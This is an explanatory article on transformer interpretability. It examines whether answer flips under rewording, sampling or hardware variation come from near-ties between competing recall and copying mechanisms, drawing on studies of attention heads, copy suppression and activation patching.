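# Competition between internal mechanisms as a cause of answer flips in transformers

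## How a transformer arrives at an answer, and what counts as a flip

A language model is a program that continues text. The prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" can plausibly be continued with "Google", which repeats the statement in the prompt, or with "Apple", the fact that the model memorized in training. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) built 10,000 prompts on this pattern in *Competition of Mechanisms*. Each is a counterfactual prompt, which contains a statement that contradicts a memorized fact, followed by an unfinished sentence that the fact would complete. The two models they studied usually, but not always, repeated the statement in the prompt.

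An answer flip is a change in the model's answer when the question's meaning, and so the right answer, has not changed. Models can flip when a user rewords a prompt, when the software samples a second answer, and sometimes when the same prompt runs on different hardware. One explanation is that mechanisms inside the model compete. A mechanism is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as copying a word from the prompt. If two mechanisms favor different answers almost equally, a small disturbance can change which answer the model gives. This explanation includes three claims: that mechanisms compete, that the answers were nearly tied before the flip, and that the competition caused the near-tie. Evidence for one claim is not by itself evidence for the others, and telling them apart requires knowing something about how a transformer, the architecture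 behind most current language models, computes its answer.

### From text to scores

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token (768 numbers in GPT-2 small, the smallest version) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and Pythia-6.9B, the larger model Ortu and colleagues studied, has 32.

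Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block has several attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It computes a weight for each position so far, takes a weighted sum of the information it extracts from them, and adds the result at the current position. The MLP block transforms the information at one position without looking at the others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a rough division of labour in which heads route and combine information across the text, and MLP blocks often transform it and retrieve facts.

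Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running vector the residual stream. Write x₀ for the token's initial vector, and a and m for the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks at layer l. The update is then

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

and the state after the last layer is x₀ plus every a and every m along the way. The attention term splits further. Textbooks usually describe a layer as stacking the results of its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is algebraically the same as letting each head add its own output independently.

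To predict the next token, the model takes the residual stream at the last position, normalizes it, and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix that holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a logit for each token: the score the model gives a candidate before it turns scores into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the leading answer minus the logit of its closest rival. If "Google" leads "Apple", the margin measures how far the final state points along the "Google" direction minus the "Apple" direction. Since the final state is a sum, the margin is a sum too:

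margin ≈ (1/s) × (part from x₀ + parts from all heads + parts from all MLP blocks)

Here s is the normalization. It depends on the whole vector, so the model is not strictly linear at this step. But for any one prompt, s is a single number that all components share, so it changes the size of the parts without changing their proportions. Researchers call this breakdown direct logit attribution. In a worked case in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the parts add up to within 0.04 of the exact margin of 4.31 logits.

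Logits suit this accounting better than probabilities. If a head always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1, it adds 1 to the margin of the other name, whatever the rest of the model does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, contrast this with probability, where adding 2 to an answer's logit may raise its probability by one percentage point or forty, depending on the baseline.

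The sum also shows why a small margin proves so little by itself. Take three invented cases:

| What the components add for "Google" and for "Apple" | Margin | Strong opposition? | Close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 against 5.8 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 against 0.1 | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| 9.0 against 5.0 | 4.0 | Yes | No |

The top two rows can't be distinguished from the output alone, but only the top row fits the explanation of evenly matched rivals. The bottom row has plenty of competition but no tie. A breakdown into parts can separate these cases, but it counts only direct contributions. A head in an early layer may affect the answer only by changing what a later head attends to, in which case the breakdown attributes that effect to the later head.

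### From scores to a printed answer

The model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The software around the model then picks a token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the token with the highest logit, so a margin of 0.01 gives the same answer as a margin of 10. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Before the softmax, the software divides all logits by a setting called temperature. The lower the temperature, the more often sampling picks the token with the highest logit.

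With only two answers in play, the calculation reduces to one line:

probability of the leader = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin / temperature))

At temperature 1, a margin of 0.2 gives the leader a probability of 55%, and a margin of 4 gives it 98%. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the margin, so it raises a leader with a margin of 0.2 to about 60%. If the leader has probability p, two independent samples disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). At temperature 1, this is about 50% for a margin of 0.2 and about 3.5% for a margin of 4.

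A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of other tokens, and some of them take a share of the probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the difference between two logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, so the odds of "Google" against "Apple" still depend only on the margin between them and the temperature. The formula gives the leading answer's share of the draws that produce either answer.

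A near-tie is a margin small enough for the disturbance under discussion to reverse it. A margin of 0.2 is a near-tie if a rewording typically moves the margin by 1, but not if the only disturbance moves it by 0.001. Saying that an answer "was nearly tied" therefore means little without stating the disturbance and its size.

### Three kinds of flip

**Flips across rewordings.** Replacing "developed" with "created" in both sentences of the iPhone prompt leaves the meaning practically the same. But the tokens differ, so the initial vectors differ and every head and MLP block computes something slightly different. This changes the margin, and under greedy decoding the answer flips if the margin changes sign.

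**Flips across samples of one prompt** occur without any disturbance to the model's internal mechanisms. The same prompt gives the same logits and the same margin, and the software draws twice from the same probabilities. By the formula above, these flips are common when the margin is small, and greedy decoding eliminates them.

**Flips across runs that should be identical.** The answers differ even though the prompt, weights and decoding rule are the same, and decoding is greedy or uses a fixed random seed. In this case the margin does change, usually by very little, because rounding error depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

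Rewordings and supposedly identical runs thus change the margin, while repeated sampling does not. An experimenter can easily confuse the effect of a changed margin with the effect of sampling. Suppose a researcher rewords a question, samples one answer to each version at temperature 1, and finds that half the pairs disagree. If the margin is 0.2 for both versions, sampling alone would produce that result.

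The definition also excludes some changes that look like flips. Suppose a model completes "iPhone was developed by" with "Apple", then completes it with "Google" after someone puts the redefinition in front. This is not an answer flip, because the question itself has changed, though comparing the two completions may reveal a good deal about rival mechanisms. Much of the best evidence on competition comes from counterfactual prompts like this one, so a further step is needed before it can support conclusions about flips.

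Ortu and colleagues kept only cases in which each candidate answer is a single token, so one margin determines the answer. In a longer response, the model makes a new choice at every token, and each choice becomes part of the text that later choices depend on. Two responses may first differ at an unimportant word and reach different answers fifty tokens later. The margin to examine is then the one at the first token where they differ, even though that token may have no obvious connection with the final answer.

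### Recall, copying, and the tools for studying them

Factual recall means producing an answer from what the model memorized in training. According to earlier findings that Ortu and colleagues summarize, MLP blocks in early layers add related attributes to the vector at the subject ("iPhone"), and attention blocks in late layers select the relevant attribute and write it to the last position.

In-context copying means producing an answer by repeating a token that appears in the prompt. Attention heads called induction heads do much of this copying, with help from a head in an earlier layer. In the iPhone prompt, the earlier head records at the position of "Google" that the preceding token was "by". When the model reaches the second "by", the induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the logit of "Google". Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in small models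 without MLP blocks and found that these heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. Their one-layer models also copied, but more crudely, because a head could only raise the probability of an earlier token where that token was a plausible successor to the current one.

The logit lens reads an intermediate state as if it were the final one, to see which tokens it ranks highest. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, such as layer 6, which amounts to deleting everything that later layers would have added. nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* and found that GPT-2's intermediate predictions converged on the final output, often well before the last layer. In one test, the correct continuation was a copy of the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, and it became the top prediction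 only in the very last layers.

The method is known to be weak in early layers, because the model isn't trained to make its early states readable by the final unembedding matrix, and the same information may take a different form at different depths. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For two other models, the top reading in more than half the layers was often the input token. Their tuned lens addresses this by learning a correction for each layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also reports that very common tokens dominate early readings. An early lead for "Apple" over "Google" is therefore poor evidence that the recall mechanism acted first. Even a sound reading shows only that information is present, and *PatchLens* (2026) notes that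 later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10.

Activation patching tests whether an internal state affects the output by replacing it with the state from another run and measuring how the output changes. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP block, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved output in place of the block's own. If the logits shift from "Rome" toward "Paris", that block carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The same procedure works on two wordings of one question that received different answers.

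Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and the way the prompt is corrupted can lead to different conclusions about which components matter. If a researcher studying flips records only whether the answer changed, one contributor among many may look decisive because it happened to push the total past the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, which for two candidate answers is the margin.

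Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting its output to zero or by replacing it with its average over a dataset, to see what stops working. It is less precise than patching because it disturbs everything the component was doing, not just the part that differs between two prompts. It can also understate a component's importance, because other heads may compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other heads compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution.

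Head scaling increases or decreases a head's influence without removing it. Ortu and colleagues multiplied the weight that selected heads gave to the position of the counterfactual word ("Google" in the iPhone prompt) and left the heads' other weights unchanged. They tried factors of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and settled on 5. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so a factor of 5 makes that position's contribution five times as large. Unlike ablation, scaling lets a researcher strengthen one mechanism gradually and record the point at which the margin crosses zero.

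## The case for near-ties between rival mechanisms

According to the near-tie hypothesis, an answer can flip when two mechanisms favor different answers and their contributions to the margin nearly cancel. A small disturbance, such as a rewording, changes the strength of one mechanism more than the other. The margin then changes sign, and under greedy decoding the model gives the other answer.

The near-tie hypothesis is appealing partly because it assumes little. A model can flip even when both mechanisms work properly, because it may recall the fact strongly and copy the statement in the prompt equally well. Near-ties can also arise by chance. If the margins on a set of questions were spread evenly from −5 to 5, about 4% of them would lie within 0.2 of zero. The hypothesis can therefore explain why a model flips on some questions but not on similar ones. A model that flipped on half of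 all questions after trivial rewordings would be harder to explain, because the hypothesis would also have to account for why near-ties were so common.

### What researchers have claimed

Rivalry between mechanisms has the most published support. Ortu and colleagues describe recall and copying as competitors and trace how one comes to dominate the prediction. They make no claim about rewordings and leave the question of how their findings depend on prompt structure to future work. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, also describe "competition within the model" when a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London. They used a single template and varied the country and the city but not the wording.

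*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) scores each of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL by its importance for the memorized answer and for the answer in the prompt. The top 5% on each score are the "memory heads" and "context heads", respectively. The conflict between the two answers arises at the last token, where the two groups of heads bring together inconsistent information.

This work suggests but does not show that the contributions nearly cancel on the prompts that flip. There is partial evidence that small disturbances affect parts of the model unequally. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, appended one word to questions with short answers and decoded greedily, so sampling cannot explain the changes. Random words such as "banana" cut the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B from 24.4% to 15.7%. In three open models, appended words increased the activity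 of nodes sensitive to the added word and reduced that of nodes the researchers regard as core to the reasoning.

The effect is unequal, but the two groups of nodes do not represent rival answers, and the study did not test whether the answers that changed had started close to a tie. When the models could write free-form answers, the effects on accuracy were smaller and mostly not significant.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full explanation. It attributes some prompt-dependent failures to a competing task. An ambiguous example activates heads associated with the wrong task, while the heads for the intended task respond more weakly. But this competition is between two readings of the task, and the paper emphasizes weak activation more than an even match. Explaining flips across rewordings by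 a near-tie between recall and copying requires combining findings that were reported separately.

### A model with two mechanisms

An invented example shows what follows if the hypothesis is right. Suppose that only two mechanisms affect the margin in the iPhone prompt. Recall adds r logits in favor of "Apple" over "Google", and copying adds c logits in favor of "Google" over "Apple". Then

margin of "Apple" over "Google" = r − c

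Each mechanism's strength has to be measured as a difference between the two answers' logits, because raising every token's logit by the same amount leaves all probabilities unchanged. High logits for "Apple" and "Google" would therefore not by themselves show that two strong mechanisms were at work.

| Case | Recall (r) | Copying (c) | Margin | Margin if copying rises 5% | Margin if both rise 5% | Rise in copying that produces an exact tie |
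|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.2 | −0.19 | 0.21 | 2.6% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.185 | 0.21 | 67% |
| C | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 100% |

In the earlier table of invented cases, case A is a tie caused by conflict, case B is a tie caused by weak evidence, and case C has conflict but no tie.

A 5% increase in copying raises its contribution in case A from 7.8 to 8.19, which exceeds recall's 8.0, so the answer flips to "Google". The same percentage increase adds only 0.015 in case B. In case C it adds 0.2, too little to overcome a margin of 4.

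Strengthening both mechanisms by 5% does not flip the answer, because it multiplies the margin by 1.05 and cannot change its sign. Yet in case A it raises both contributions by about 0.4, which is a larger internal change than the disturbance that did flip the answer. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real models, where two rewrites of a prompt can both move the hidden states a long way while only one changes the answer. Whether the answer flips depends on how far the change moves the margin.

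Cases A and B have the same margin, so their sampling odds are also the same. Repeated sampling can't distinguish them, but rewording the prompt might.

Actual rewordings would change both strengths, and by different amounts each time. Suppose each strength varies from one wording to the next with a standard deviation of 5% of its size, following a normal distribution. If ρ is the correlation between the two variations, the standard deviation of the margin is

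0.05 × √(r² + c² − 2ρrc)

With no correlation, this comes to 0.56 in case A and 0.03 in case B, so "Google" would win on about 36% of wordings in case A and almost none in case B. If most rewordings strengthen or weaken both mechanisms together (ρ = 0.9), the share in case A drops to about 13%. Strong conflict therefore makes an answer fragile only to the extent that disturbances affect the two mechanisms separately.

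The contrast between A and B also assumes that disturbances change each mechanism in proportion to its strength, which could easily be wrong. A disturbance that added a fixed 0.3 logits to "Google" would flip both. A real model also has hundreds of other components whose contributions may vary with the wording. In a prompt like case B, that variation could be far larger than 0.03, which would make a weak-evidence tie fragile too.

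### What the hypothesis predicts

If near-ties cause flips, flips should concentrate at small margins. This is a poor test of competition because almost any account predicts it, since a small margin is easier to reverse whatever made it small. The prediction is useful mainly because frequent flips at margins much larger than the change a disturbance normally produces would count heavily against near-ties.

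The answers should also alternate between the two candidates that the mechanisms promote. After the false statement about Poland, rewordings of the question should produce "Warsaw" and "London", not a scatter of "Berlin", "Kraków" and "Prague". In Yu and colleagues' task, models named one of the two expected cities at least 80% of the time. Those prompts varied the countries and cities, so the figure doesn't test rewordings, but it shows that answers can concentrate on two candidates. If weak evidence caused the flips, the answers would scatter more often, because no mechanism would raise two particular tokens well above the rest. The prediction doesn't help distinguish these explanations on yes-or-no questions, where the format limits the answers to two.

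Scaling one mechanism should move the switching point smoothly. Multiplying copying by a factor k produces a tie at k = r/c, which is 1.026 in case A, 1.67 in case B and 2 in case C. Weakening recall by 1% in case A lowers the switching point to 1.015. Across many prompts with different ratios, the share of copied answers should rise gradually as k increases. Yu and colleagues did see the shares of memorized and copied answers shift as they scaled a single head.

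A near-tie, however, is indicated by how little k must move from 1 before the answer switches. A switch alone is not evidence of one, because a large enough factor also flips case C. Prompts that flip under rewording should need only a small change in k.

The prediction most specific to the hypothesis is that, at the same margin, answers flip more often when mechanisms conflict than when the evidence is weak. To test it, a researcher would match prompts by margin, estimate the opposing contributions in each, apply the same kinds of rewording and compare the flip rates. If answers flipped no more often under strong opposition than under weak opposition, measuring the competition would not predict flips any better than the margin alone. A negative result could also mean that the rewordings strengthened or weakened both mechanisms together, so the researcher would need to measure that too.

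### Evidence that accumulates in log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a related account in terms of behavior instead of components. They model a language model as if it held a degree of belief in a "concept", such as a psychopathic persona, and updated that belief by Bayes' rule. The log-odds of the concept are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence. If the answers "Yes" and "No" correspond to the concept and its absence, the log-odds at temperature 1 equal the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. Their equation is

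log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples in the prompt, each a question with the answer that the persona would give. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to push behavior in some direction, and m is its strength. The log-odds with no examples and no steering is b, which is negative for a persona that the model does not normally adopt. The constants a and γ determine how much steering and examples count, respectively, and α makes each further example count for less.

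The last term represents the total evidence from N examples. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner in this task, every example that fits the persona adds the same amount of evidence against the alternative, so the total grows in proportion to N. Earlier studies had found that language models gain less from later examples, following a power law. If the nth example contributes about A·n^(−α), the sum over N examples is roughly γ·N^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α).

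The steering term a·m follows from the assumption that the model represents a concept as a direction in its internal state. Under that assumption, adding m times that direction changes the log-odds in proportion to m.

The model begins to favor the persona's answer when the log-odds reach zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and no steering, the log-odds are √N − 4 and the answer switches at 16 examples. The persona's answer has a probability of 2% with no examples, 27% with nine, 73% with 25 and 99.8% with a hundred. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds brings the switch forward to nine examples. The evidence builds up gradually, but under greedy decoding the answer changes at a single point.

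Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five personas that included psychopathy and narcissism. For each persona, 1,000 questions asked whether the model would make a given statement. The persona would answer "Yes" to half of them, so a general tendency to say "Yes" would not help the model match the persona. They used 25 context lengths from 0 to 128 examples and 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10, and drew 100 random sequences of examples for each setting.

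They computed the steering vector by subtracting the model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average activations on a contrasting set. They then fitted a, b, γ and α to the average probabilities and checked the predictions on steering strengths left out of the fit. The predicted and observed probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The correlation for the predicted switching points was 0.97.

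The results replicated in other models. The correlation for switching points was 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-70B needed far fewer examples to adopt a persona, but the equation still predicted its probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to show.

In Llama-3.1-8B, however, steering followed the equation only at strengths of about −3 to 3 for three personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Outside these ranges, the probability of the persona's answer drifted toward 50%, even after many examples. A margin near zero there reflects a breakdown of the signal, not a balance between rival mechanisms. In phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

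These experiments support two parts of the near-tie hypothesis: separate influences can add up in log-odds, and a slight change in one of them can switch the answer near the threshold. They do not test answer flips, because extra examples and steering deliberately push the model toward a persona, whereas a rewording should not change the right answer. The equation also describes averages over many prompts, so a close fit is weak evidence about whether a particular question will flip.

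Applying the equation to rewordings requires the further assumption that a new wording slightly changes b or γ. The distinction between cases A and B then reappears. With b = −4 and 16 examples, the log-odds are zero, and a 5% rise in γ increases them to 0.2, making one answer more likely than the other. For a concept with b = 0 and no examples, the log-odds are also zero, but a 5% rise in γ doesn't change them.

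The same heads could carry both the model's initial leaning and the evidence from the examples, so the terms of the equation need not correspond to separate mechanisms. Yang and colleagues found that more examples activate more lexical task heads, which are attention heads whose output, read as words, names the task. The outputs of these heads also grow larger. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be one way a transformer accumulates evidence.

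### Where the additive model can fail

The two-mechanism model assumes that recall and copying make separate contributions that add. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found support for this kind of addition within recall, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads read the subject and promote things connected with it, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Other heads read the relation and promote many countries. Both groups promote "Italy", and the sum is more reliable than any single contribution.

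Some of the attention heads that read the subject do so regardless of what the prompt asks, so they promote "basketball" even when the question is about Michael Jordan's country. Recall therefore routinely produces support for wrong answers, and mechanisms can compete even when the prompt contains no contradiction.

Normalization complicates the sum. The final normalization factor scales all contributions equally, so it cannot change the sign of the margin. But the factor differs between prompts, as Chughtai and colleagues note, so a contribution of 8.0 under one wording and 7.6 under another may reflect a change of scale, not a weaker mechanism. The model also normalizes the residual stream before every attention and MLP block. A stronger copying signal in an early layer therefore shrinks the other signals that later blocks read, and it may be impossible to strengthen copying by 5% without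 changing recall.

Later layers also respond to earlier ones. Ortu and colleagues found that the factual answer gained mostly from copy suppression, in which certain heads lower the logit of a token that already appears in the prompt. If suppression grows along with copying, later heads cancel part of any increase in copying. Suppose they removed 70% of the extra 0.39 in case A. Copying would gain only 0.12, and the model would still answer "Apple". This self-repair would make answers under conflict less fragile than the simple model implies.

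The dependence can also work in the opposite direction. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that six models did not use the memorized answer in over 60% of cases when an unrelated passage came before the question. Text that gives the copying mechanism something to copy may therefore also weaken recall. In case A, neither a 2% rise in copying nor a 2% fall in recall would flip the answer alone, but the two together would.

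Rival mechanisms are harder to separate when they share components. Chughtai and colleagues describe "mixed heads" that take information from both the subject and the relation, but they could still separate the two contributions by tracing which tokens each came from. This tracing helps less if a component switches from supporting one mechanism to supporting the other.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports the effects of removing the attention block, the MLP block or both from individual layers. Nearly every removal made the memorized answer less likely on prompts without a conflict, but more likely on prompts where a coherent passage contradicted it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions is not necessarily the sum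 of their separate effects.

A rewording might then change which answer a head contributes to, not just how much it contributes. If a head that contributed 1 logit to "Apple" switched to contributing 1 logit to "Google", the margin would move by 2 logits, ten times the margin in case A. The answer could flip even if the original margin was too large to count as a near-tie given ordinary variation.

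The choice between memory and prompt may also happen before the rival answers reach the logits. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) identifies a single direction in one layer that acts as a knob. A model's position along this direction encodes whether the answer will follow the prompt or prior knowledge. If later layers responded sharply to that position, a slight disturbance near the knob's threshold could switch the model from a large margin for "Apple" to a large margin for "Google". The near-tie would then be in the knob's position, and a researcher who measured only the final logits would miss it.

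## Recalled facts against copied text

Researchers have studied the competition between recall and copying more closely than any other competition between mechanisms. The first experiments used GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and Pythia, a family of open models from 2023. Their results are now partly out of date, since later studies used newer models and found that many of the original prompts did not test recall as intended. The early experiments were also not designed to explain answer flips, and comparisons of several wordings of the same contradiction came mainly from later work.

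### World capitals

Yu and colleagues paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make about 63,000 prompts. Each prompt began with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for that country's capital. They let the model write a full sentence and checked whether it contained "Warsaw", the memorized answer, or "London", the copied one.

Pythia's training text is public, so researchers could count how often each country and city appears in its 210 million documents. Models gave the memorized capital more often for frequently mentioned countries. They also copied common cities from false statements less readily than rare ones, such as Beijing compared with Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave more memorized answers, and this preference emerged first for the most frequently mentioned countries.

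These results suggest why recall and copying might be evenly matched on some questions but not on others. If recall grows stronger from rarely mentioned countries to frequently mentioned ones, it should equal copying somewhere in between. But rewording a question about Poland doesn't change how often Poland is mentioned, so frequency could make an answer fragile, but something else would have to flip it. *Memory vs. Context?*, which repeated the experiment in 31 models, reports a clear frequency effect in only 17 of them and none in Qwen3-32B, the largest.

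To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues took 100 prompts on which Pythia-1.4B had given the memorized capital and 100 on which it had copied. They computed how much each of the model's 384 heads added to the margin between the two cities. From the heads that consistently favored one side, they selected a "memory head" in layer 15 and an "in-context head" in layer 19. They then scaled the information each head moves, using a factor of 1 to leave the head unchanged and 0 to silence it.

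Multiplying the memory head by −0.7 had the largest effect. Across all the prompts, copied answers rose from 26% to 86% (the abstract gives 88%), and memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%. The opposite change was harder to produce, as strengthening the memory head raised memorized answers only to 50%.

This is good evidence that a single head can affect which answer the model gives, but weak evidence that the answers were nearly tied. A factor of −0.7 reverses the head's output rather than just weakening it, so the head lowers the scores of tokens it used to raise. If an answer had been nearly tied, a factor slightly below 1 should have been enough to switch it. Yu and colleagues chose the factor that changed the most answers, so some prompts may have switched at factors much closer to 1. The paper reports the share of each answer at each setting, but not the point at which each prompt switched.

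The two original shares also add up to only 69%. Pythia-1.4B gave neither expected city on nearly a third of the prompts, although the paper puts the two cities' combined share at 80% or more. A two-way contest therefore describes this model less well than the paper's summary of the task suggests.

The memory head is also specialized, as the tokens its weights promote most strongly are largely geographical. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains paired with false alternatives, memorized and copied answers both became less common and invalid answers increased. Disturbing this head might flip an answer about a capital city, but the experiment gives no reason to expect the same for other facts.

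### The heads that lower "Google"

Ortu and colleagues drew their 10,000 iPhone-style prompts from CounterFact. GPT-2 small scored the copied answer above the memorized one on 96% of them. (One sentence in the paper describes the memorized answer as dominant, but that contradicts the paper's definition and its other figures.) Pythia-6.9B scored the memorized answer higher on 30% of the prompts.

The first five layers of GPT-2 small contributed almost nothing to the margin. The copied answer then pulled ahead, mainly through the attention blocks, and by the last layer both answers had average logits of around 15. Several heads in layers 7 to 10 raised the copied answer. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied about 70% of everything that counted against it. (L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero.)

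Heads L10H7 and L11H10 favor "Apple" mainly by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit, rather than by attending to "iPhone" and raising the logit of "Apple". On average, L10H7 lowers the "Google" logit by 1.13 and L11H10 lowers it by 1.05.

Ortu and colleagues found that ablating the two heads reduced the share of memorized answers in GPT-2 small from 4.13% to 0.65%, while multiplying their attention to the false word by 5 raised it to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same scaling of three heads raised the share from 30% to about 50%. The scaling in GPT-2 small changed only 2 of 33,264 attention values. The study did not examine whether an ordinary rewording ever changes those values by a comparable amount.

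Given this result, a rewording could flip the model's answer from "Google" to "Apple" without strengthening its memory of Apple. It would only have to make these heads attend more to "Google".

Ortu and colleagues also found that models recalled the fact more often when the two answers were similar. They sorted the prompts into ten groups of 1,000 by the similarity of the two words, measured with word vectors from a separate language tool. In the most similar group, Pythia-6.9B gave the memorized answer almost 45% of the time. They describe the model as more easily "confused" by similar words, but the explanation could be simpler. If two tokens have similar directions in the unembedding matrix, anything that raises one logit also raises the other, and the margin between them shrinks regardless of what the mechanisms do. Similar answers might then produce more near-ties without any increase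 in competition. Testing this would require the margin for each prompt, but the paper gives only the share of memorized answers.

### Copy suppression, true statements included

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already studied L10H7 and found that it suppresses copying on a variety of text. The paper also connected copy suppression with backup behavior, in which some heads compensate for the loss of others. On counterfactual prompts, then, the heads might suppress "Google" because it conflicts with what the model memorized, or merely because it already appears in the prompt.

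In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) used true statements to test whether the heads suppress only falsehoods. In prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", memory and the prompt agree, so strengthening heads that suppress only falsehoods should make little difference. But the share of correct answers in GPT-2 small fell below 90% when the heads were strengthened by a factor of 5, and below 70% at a factor of 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at a factor of 10, and its wrong continuations were mostly "the" or "also".

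The heads therefore suppress repetition in general. They help the model give the memorized answer in a counterfactual prompt because the repeated word happens to be false. As a control, Campregher and colleagues scaled randomly chosen heads from the same layers of GPT-2 small on the original prompts. The model mostly continued to copy at factors up to 10, so the effect depends on the particular heads that suppress repetition.

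Some of the apparent recall was probably copying too. Campregher and colleagues found that the subject contains the right answer in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, as it would in a question about who makes the "Honda Aviator". With the two heads scaled by 10, GPT-2 small answered 71% of these prompts correctly. On the others, it gave the right answer only 23% of the time and neither candidate 45% of the time. Suppressing one copied word may have let the model copy the right answer from the subject instead.

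The results for Pythia-6.9B are better evidence of real recall. Only 29% of its prompts contained the answer, and on the rest, scaling the heads still raised the share of correct answers from about 30% to about 40%. However, this increase is much smaller than the headline result for GPT-2.

The other replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), found a problem with the selection of prompts. Ortu and colleagues intended to include only facts that the model could complete correctly without the false statement. This was true of 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts for Pythia-6.9B but only 5,179 of those for GPT-2 small. On almost half of the GPT-2 prompts, the memorized answer was not the model's first choice even when nothing contradicted it. When the model copies the false answer on those prompts, the cause may be weak recall more than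 strong copying.

Dotsinski and colleagues rebuilt the datasets with the filter applied. The main findings about layers and heads held up in both models, so the faulty selection is unlikely to have produced them. It is secure to conclude that heads push in opposite directions in these models, but much less secure to conclude that a strong memory opposes a strong tendency to copy in GPT-2 small.

### What happens when the false statement is reworded

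Campregher and colleagues came closest to testing flips by rewording Ortu and colleagues' prompts. "iPhone was developed by Google" became "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" or "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by Google". They applied these patterns to the false statement, the unfinished sentence or both, and counted how often GPT-2 small gave the memorized answer. They also repeated the scaling of L10H7 and L11H10 under each wording.

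| False statement | Unfinished sentence | Memorized answers out of 10,000 | With attention doubled | With attention × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 |
| "Consider…" | Plain | 2,186 | 4,895 | 7,651 |
| "Many people know…" | Plain | 1,928 | 4,465 | 6,988 |
| "Many people know…" | "Many people know…" | 10 | 82 | 2,990 |

The first three rows make the same false claim and end with the same unfinished sentence. Yet adding "Consider" to the claim raised the number of memorized answers from 412 to 2,186. At least 1,774 prompts, or nearly 18%, must therefore have switched to the memorized answer because of wording alone. The total number of flips may be higher, since some prompts could have switched the other way.

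Sentence structure seems to matter more than the particular words. When both sentences followed the "Many people know" pattern, the model almost never recalled the fact. Campregher and colleagues suggest that a difference in structure makes it less clear that the model should repeat the first sentence. The words before the gap ("was developed by") are the same in every version. An induction head that matched only the preceding word should have copied equally well in all of them, so copying must depend on a wider match.

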